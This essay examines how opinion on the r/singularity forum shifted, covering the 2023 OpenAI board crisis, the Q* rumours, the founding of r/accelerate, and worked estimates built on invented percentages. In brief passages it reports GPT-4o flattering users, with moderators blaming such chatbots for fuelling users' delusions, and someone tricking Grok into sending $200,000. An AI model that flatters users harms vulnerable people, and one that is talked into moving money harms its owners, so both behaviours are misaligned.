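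By Saturday two explanations were circulating. According to Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?*, sources told the reporter Kara Swisher that the profit-seeking side of OpenAI was at odds with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. But Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices.

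On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shear had called himself a doomer and wanted AI progress to slow down, according to Vice's *'I'm a Doomer'*.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, said it would hire Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. The employees complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations and had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Murati signed first and Sutskever twelfth. Sutskever had written that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

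Altman returned late on Tuesday 21 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

### A thread about Quora

Only one r/singularity thread from those days is documented, and it has little to do with decels. On 20 November a user asked how on earth the head of Quora could be on OpenAI's board. A screenshot on Know Your Meme, taken about twelve hours later, shows the post with a score of 355 and 142 comments but doesn't include the replies.

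The user pointed out that ChatGPT threatened Quora's business, and that Quora also ran Poe, where people could build chatbots and earn money from them. OpenAI had announced a similar product, called GPTs, on 6 November. The user therefore suspected D'Angelo of sabotaging a competitor, and guessed that the outside directors had needed only Sutskever's vote for a majority. The user was right about the count, since his vote gave them four of the six.

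This theory is about money, and part of it was sound. D'Angelo had a conflict of interest, though no evidence has emerged that he acted on it. The user also asked whether the arrangement was even legal, which is very different from e/acc's hostility to rules. There is no record of how r/singularity reacted to the dismissal, to Shear, or to Altman's return. On X (formerly Twitter), people were joking within hours that Yudkowsky was behind the dismissal, but X was e/acc's main platform and may have been quite unlike the forum.

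### Was it a coup by safety advocates?

There were decent reasons to link Altman's dismissal to effective altruism. Toner and McCauley, two of the four directors who dismissed him, had ties to the movement, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum noted in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. In October, Toner had published a paper that praised the caution of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Two days before the dismissal, Sutskever saw executives write in a chat that effective altruism was the real problem and that OpenAI needed to cut its links to it, according to a comment under LessWrong's *OpenAI facts from a weekend*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

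Later evidence counts against the idea that the directors acted to slow AI down. When Shear took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. When Toner left the board, she wrote that the directors had not acted to slow OpenAI's work, and that the issue was whether they could supervise the company.

Toner gave details in May 2024 on The TED AI Show podcast. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman did not tell the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, and had lied to other directors to try to get her removed over the paper.

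The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who oversaw the review had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so the part that favours him deserves some suspicion. However, Toner, who had a strong motive to dispute a review that vindicated Altman, gives the same cause for his dismissal.

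Sutskever's testimony, which became public in November 2025 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, supports the same conclusion. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Zvi, 2025, *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*). TBPN Digest's *Ilya Sutskever's deposition reveals OpenAI coup was 'rushed'* (2025) describes a year-long effort that involved Murati, and adds that Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience. The r/singularity user who thought the other directors had to persuade Sutskever was therefore probably wrong. The testimony also makes it hard to divide OpenAI into two camps, because Murati and Sutskever both helped build the case against Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return.

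The "decels against accelerationists" reading is still partly plausible. After the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which a board devoted to commercial growth would hardly have considered, though Sutskever opposed it. If Toner is right that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, the question of his honesty also involved safety, because directors can't judge risks that nobody tells them about. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) goes further and attributes the crisis to an unresolved conflict between rapid commercialisation and caution. It lists senior researchers who left in the following year, including Sutskever. Those departures are good evidence that the conflict existed, but weak evidence about the board's motive, since some people may have left because of how the crisis ended.

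### Q* and the hidden breakthrough

The other popular explanation was that OpenAI had built something frightening. r/singularity already had a connection with this idea because Altman had commented there on 26 September 2023 that "AGI has been achieved internally", his first Reddit comment in seven years according to *Sam Altman teases AGI* (Cheung, 2023). DailyAI reported that he soon edited the comment to say that he was joking and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment.

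The day after Altman's return, two people told Reuters that researchers had written to the board before his dismissal about a discovery that could threaten humanity (*Exclusive-OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, 2023). The project was called Q*, pronounced "Q star", and its model could solve some math problems at the level of schoolchildren. People guessed from the name that it combined Q-learning, in which a program learns the value of each possible action by trial and error, with A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path to a goal.

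Reuters had not seen the letter, and its sources described it as one factor among several grievances. Another grievance, according to the version OODA Loop carried, was that OpenAI was commercialising advances before understanding their consequences. The Verge then reported, citing its own source, that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

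Musk asked on Twitter what had scared Sutskever so much, and "What did Ilya see?" became a catchphrase, according to Manning's *What did Ilya see?* The reaction on r/singularity to the Q* report is undocumented, but the Daily Dot reported that when Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, posters there speculated about whether OpenAI's recent moves had driven them out.

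Q* was probably real. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. In September, the company released the result as o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. People who suspected an important advance in November 2023 were therefore right about the research. But neither Toner's account nor the published summary of WilmerHale's review supports their further claim that the advance was the reason for Altman's dismissal.

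## How opinion shifted, and why r/accelerate was founded

Between 2024 and 2026, people in both camps came to think that r/singularity had moved away from the accelerationists. At least one LessWrong user welcomed the change, while some accelerationists who disliked it gathered on a separate subreddit, r/accelerate. No known study tracks opinion on the forum over those years, so the evidence for a shift is a few people's impressions, the threads they mentioned, and some membership figures.

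### Signs of a change

The clearest claim of a shift comes from the LessWrong user Convolutions, who wrote that r/singularity had become "much more safety-pilled", meaning more worried about the dangers of AI, than it was six months earlier. The comment probably dates from early 2025, but the surviving copy gives only its age in months. Convolutions thought even traditionally accelerationist communities were changing because their members were looking at the facts, and wanted others to welcome the change.

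Convolutions cited no threads and counted nothing, and used the claim to argue that a quarrel then happening on LessWrong would divide communities that were starting to agree. In the same comment, Convolutions suspected that the quarrel was "bot-ish and manufactured", but admitted that this was just a feeling. Regular readers do notice when a forum's tone changes, so the remark is some evidence, but it is only one person's impression of six months.

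The quarrel was about Kat Woods, an AI-safety advocate who posted many memes about AI risk on Reddit. Another LessWrong user, just_browsing, had complained about them in a post called *Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods*. just_browsing agreed that AI safety was a pressing problem but found the memes unfunny and overconfident. One seemed to imply that every objection to extinction risk was easy to debunk and that only stupid people still had doubts, when many thoughtful people had studied the question and found it hard. just_browsing also feared that bad memes would stop people taking AI safety seriously, and suggested that the animal-rights group PETA might have put people off vegetarianism in the same way.

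A defender of the memes, seed, replied that LessWrong users try to explain rather than persuade, but that Reddit users never agreed to that rule. AI safety advocates want to stop companies from deploying unsafe AI, seed argued, and appealing to feelings can help with that without misleading anybody. The user added that many of the memes rebutted bad arguments, and listed PETA's successes to show that its methods worked. For example, McDonald's agreed to basic animal welfare improvements after two years of negotiations and more than 400 demonstrations.

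The PETA comparison doesn't help either of them much. seed took the list from PETA's own website, and most of the successes on it came from protests, negotiations and undercover investigations, which are very different from memes. just_browsing admitted not knowing much about PETA. seed did not subscribe to the subreddits where Woods posted and had no opinion on whether the memes suited them. There is also no count of how many of the memes appeared on r/singularity. The dispute shows that AI-risk advocates were campaigning on Reddit by then, but it is poor evidence that they were winning people over.

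By the spring of 2026 extinction was no longer among the forum's main subjects, at least in The Lurk Report's account of one month. Robots were the most popular subject, with 26 posts, more than 48,000 upvotes and more than 8,700 comments. Users also argued about whether anyone was checking AI-written textbook material, and about somebody who had tricked the chatbot Grok into sending $200,000. The newsletter's writer thought users had become less interested in how fast AI was improving than in what would happen when people used it.

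This account is more detailed than Convolutions's remark, but one writer chose the threads and grouped them to fit a theme. There is no similar account of a month in 2023 to compare it with, so it can't establish that the subjects were new. Some were not, since in December 2022 users were already discussing life after jobs.

### Three worries that "decel" runs together

If r/singularity did become less accelerationist, at least three changes could explain it. More users may have come to fear extinction. More may have come to fear losing their jobs, or living under whoever owned the machines. Or more may have come to doubt that AI worked as well as its makers said. An angry accelerationist might call all of these people decels, but they believe and want different things.

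Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has a strong reason to want AI development halted. Someone who fears concentrated power may not care how fast it moves, and might prefer that companies release their models for anyone to download, which many people who fear extinction would consider reckless. A person who thinks AI doesn't work has no particular reason to want it slowed down.

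Convolutions's word "safety-pilled" suggests fear of extinction, although it could cover milder worries. The threads in The Lurk Report fit the other two changes better. In the one about basic income, a commenter wrote that regular payments would not be enough "if 20 people owned everything" and called for collective ownership of the world's enterprises. In another, someone joked that Anthropic would reach 100 per cent of global GDP in 21 months. The joke, which nobody meant as a forecast, depends on readers already knowing the idea of one company owning the economy.

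This worry can grow even if people stay just as excited about what AI can do. The people who in 2022 looked forward to life after jobs mostly assumed they would share in the proceeds, and only one of them raised the need for equity. A user who still expects AI to do all the work but no longer expects a share has changed their view of politics rather than of AI.

Doubt is harder to identify, because enthusiasts can also demand better evidence. Under a video of an acrobatic robot, one user complained about the acrobatics and asked to see it do laundry and fold clothes. Another wrote that making robots reliable in the real world was a different matter from making them. Both comments are sceptical about the demonstration, but the user who asked about laundry presumably wants useful robots soon. In the same month, users argued about whether a mathematical result found with a model's help should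 change their forecasts, which is a dispute about timing among people who take the technology seriously.

### A board without decels

r/accelerate began as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to more sceptical technology forums, according to the Latin Times (2025), which gives r/singularity and r/futurology as examples of the sceptical kind. That would have been a strange thing to call r/singularity in early 2023, when its comments about AI were more often positive than negative. It is unclear who founded r/accelerate and exactly when, but it existed by early June 2025.

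Its size and exact rule are also uncertain. In January 2026, Notifier, which doesn't name the boards it lists, had two that excluded decels. One had 30,911 members. Its moderators described them as techno-accelerationists and AI maximalists, and said "Luddites, Decels, & Anti-AIs" were not welcome. The other was the board of 125 members that also excluded neutrals. Its description presents it as an alternative to r/singularity, r/technology, r/futurology and r/artificial, all of which had become "overpopulated", presumably with decels and neutrals.

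r/accelerate is probably the larger board, because its moderators had already banned over 100 people for a single reason by mid-2025, which would be a lot for a board of 125. But the smaller board's description is closer to the Latin Times' account, so neither match is certain. If r/accelerate is the larger one, r/singularity had about 123 times as many members.

There is a reasonable case for a rule against decels. On a forum that ranks posts by votes, the majority can keep burying a minority's posts, and a thread about a new model can easily turn into another argument about whether the model should exist. People who have made up their minds about that may want somewhere to discuss what the model does. But they will seldom meet a good objection there, and their agreement with one another is no longer evidence that they are right, since the moderators have removed the people who disagree.

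The moderators also have to decide who is a decel. For example, someone who accepts Bostrom's case for a brief pause after reaching AGI is an accelerationist until that point but then becomes a decel.

r/accelerate's moderators don't ban only opponents of AI. In *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, 404 Media reported that they had also been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. The moderators said they had banned over 100 such users and that more had been turning up that month. One moderator blamed large language models, the systems behind chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery). The Latin Times adds that OpenAI had recently admitted that its GPT-4o model tended to give overly supportive, insincere answers because the company had focused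 on short-term user feedback.

The figure of 100 comes from the moderators, who were judging strangers' mental health from their posts. Even so, the bans are evidence against the idea that r/accelerate accepts any claim favorable to AI. The moderator also blamed a popular AI product for harming vulnerable people, which is a safety complaint in the ordinary sense. The moderator remained an accelerationist, and the two positions don't obviously conflict, since a person can want companies to fix a chatbot that flatters people and still want the next model as soon as possible.

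### Three events that could test the shift

Threads about particular events would be better evidence than general impressions, because users on all sides would be reacting to the same thing on the same day. At least three events would be good candidates. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length version of the argument Yudkowsky made in TIME. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the training of its next model. r/singularity's threads about these events remain unexamined, so it is unknown whether users were more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's book than his critics had been to him in 2023.

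The delay is the most interesting of the three because a leading company voluntarily did, for a few weeks, part of what the pause letter had asked every laboratory to do for six months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

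A thread about this would need careful reading, because nearly everyone has some reason to complain and a count of hostile comments would not distinguish those reasons. A user who fears extinction might call six weeks far too short. Someone worried about concentrated power might ask why one company gets to decide. A person who thinks AI is mostly hype might suspect a publicity stunt, and an accelerationist might object that people would die because of the delay.

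### Did newcomers change the forum?

r/singularity grew so much after mid-2023 that its opinions could have changed without any member changing theirs. Suppose that 60 per cent of the 955,000 early members are accelerationists, but only 30 per cent of the roughly 3.05 million people who joined later. Both percentages are invented. The accelerationist share is then

(0.6 × 955,000 + 0.3 × 3,050,000) ÷ 4,005,000 = 1,488,000 ÷ 4,005,000,

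or about 37 per cent. The number of accelerationists has more than doubled, from 573,000 to almost 1.5 million, yet they have gone from a clear majority to a minority. An early member could feel surrounded by decels even though nobody had left or been persuaded of anything. Without any newcomers, a fall of the same size would require 38 per cent of the accelerationists to change their minds.

The timing fits this explanation less well. The Hive Index shows 1.8 million people joining in 2024, but only 342,000 in 2025 and 223,000 in 2026 up to November. Even in September 2026, the busiest month of the past year, only 39,000 people joined, about 1 per cent of the membership. The table uses these figures to work back from the present total, and keeps the same invented percentages. The row for mid-2024 assumes people joined at a steady rate that year.

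| Date | Members | Accelerationist share |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 0.96 million | 60% |
| End of 2023 | 1.64 million | 47% |
| Mid-2024 | 2.54 million | 41% |
| End of 2024 | 3.44 million | 38% |
| Late 2026 | 4.0 million | 37% |

Most of the fall comes before mid-2024. If Convolutions was writing in early 2025, the share would have dropped by about three percentage points over the six months in question, which hardly anyone would notice from reading threads. The share barely moves after 2024. Different percentages would change these figures, but the rush of newcomers was over by the end of 2024 whatever they believed. Newcomers could explain why the forum felt different in 2025 than in early 2023, but they are a poor explanation for a sudden change around the start of 2025 or anything after it.

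### Persuasion, prolific posters and departures

Convolutions favoured the simplest alternative, that people looked at the facts and changed their minds. This is quite possible and could explain a shift at any date, but nothing documented on r/singularity shows a user changing their mind this way. Even if many did, it would matter which facts had moved them. A user who read about a failed alignment test and a user who lost a job to a chatbot might both stop calling themselves accelerationists, but only the first would be more afraid of extinction.

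just_browsing noticed something different, which was that several subreddits had changed over six months or more and were coming to resemble one another. just_browsing put this down partly to "power users such as Kat Woods". A few people who post every day can change what everybody else sees, and readers may then mistake the new posts for a new majority. This explanation fits a change within six months better than the newcomers do. It would also mean that the shift was rather shallow, and that it might reverse if those people got bored.

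Departures could have a similar effect. Imagine that 10,000 people comment regularly on r/singularity and that half of them are accelerationists. If 2,000 of the accelerationists move to another board, 3,000 remain among 8,000 commenters, and their share falls from 50 per cent to 37.5. The forum would lose about one member in 2,000, too few to notice in the membership figures, but its comments would read quite differently. A board of 31,000 could easily hold that many former regulars. Each departure also makes the forum less welcoming to the accelerationists who stay, which can lead more of them to leave.

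How far this happened is uncertain, because Reddit users can join r/accelerate without leaving r/singularity. The order of events is also unclear. The founders complained that other forums had already become too sceptical, which suggests that some change came before they left and their departure added to it. But without a founding date, or a firm date for Convolutions's comment, nobody can say how much of the change Convolutions noticed came before the split.

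Prolific posters and departures seem to be the most likely causes of a shift within six months, because both work through the few people who write most of what everyone else reads. Persuasion may also have contributed.

### Why scores and member counts can't settle it

Woods's memes got high scores, which may mean that Redditors had warmed to AI safety or, as just_browsing pointed out, that people who disliked the memes had stopped visiting and left those who enjoyed them to vote. Any comparison between 2023 and 2026 has the same problem, because different people were voting. People can also vote on a subreddit's posts without subscribing, so a post that reaches Reddit's front page collects votes from outsiders.

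A score also doesn't show how much readers disagreed. A post with 500 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 5,500 upvotes and 5,000 downvotes, although the second divided its readers almost evenly. And many votes have nothing to do with opinions about AI. Someone may upvote a joke about extinction only because it is funny. The Hive Index's late-2026 listing shows 67 posts under the forum's five most common labels, and users had labeled 20 of them "Meme" or "Shitposting".

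Member counts have the opposite weakness, since the four million still includes people who joined in the ChatGPT rush of 2023 and never came back. The Hive Index also sorts recent posts by topic, and puts 17 under "Hate" and 14 under "Tired", against 8 under "Singularity". The labels don't show whether people hated AI, the companies that make it, or each other, so they don't establish that the forum was souring on its subject.

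just_browsing knew of no way to see what a subreddit's front page had looked like on a past date. Following individual accounts would get round part of this problem, because old Reddit comments usually keep their author's username. A researcher could take a random sample of people who commented on r/singularity in early 2023, find what the same people wrote there in 2025, and read the comments for each of the three worries separately. If the same accounts had become more fearful, then people had changed their minds. If they had gone quiet on r/singularity and turned up on r/accelerate, the accelerationists had left. And if they were still there and as keen as ever, the change must have come from newcomers or from a few prolific posters.
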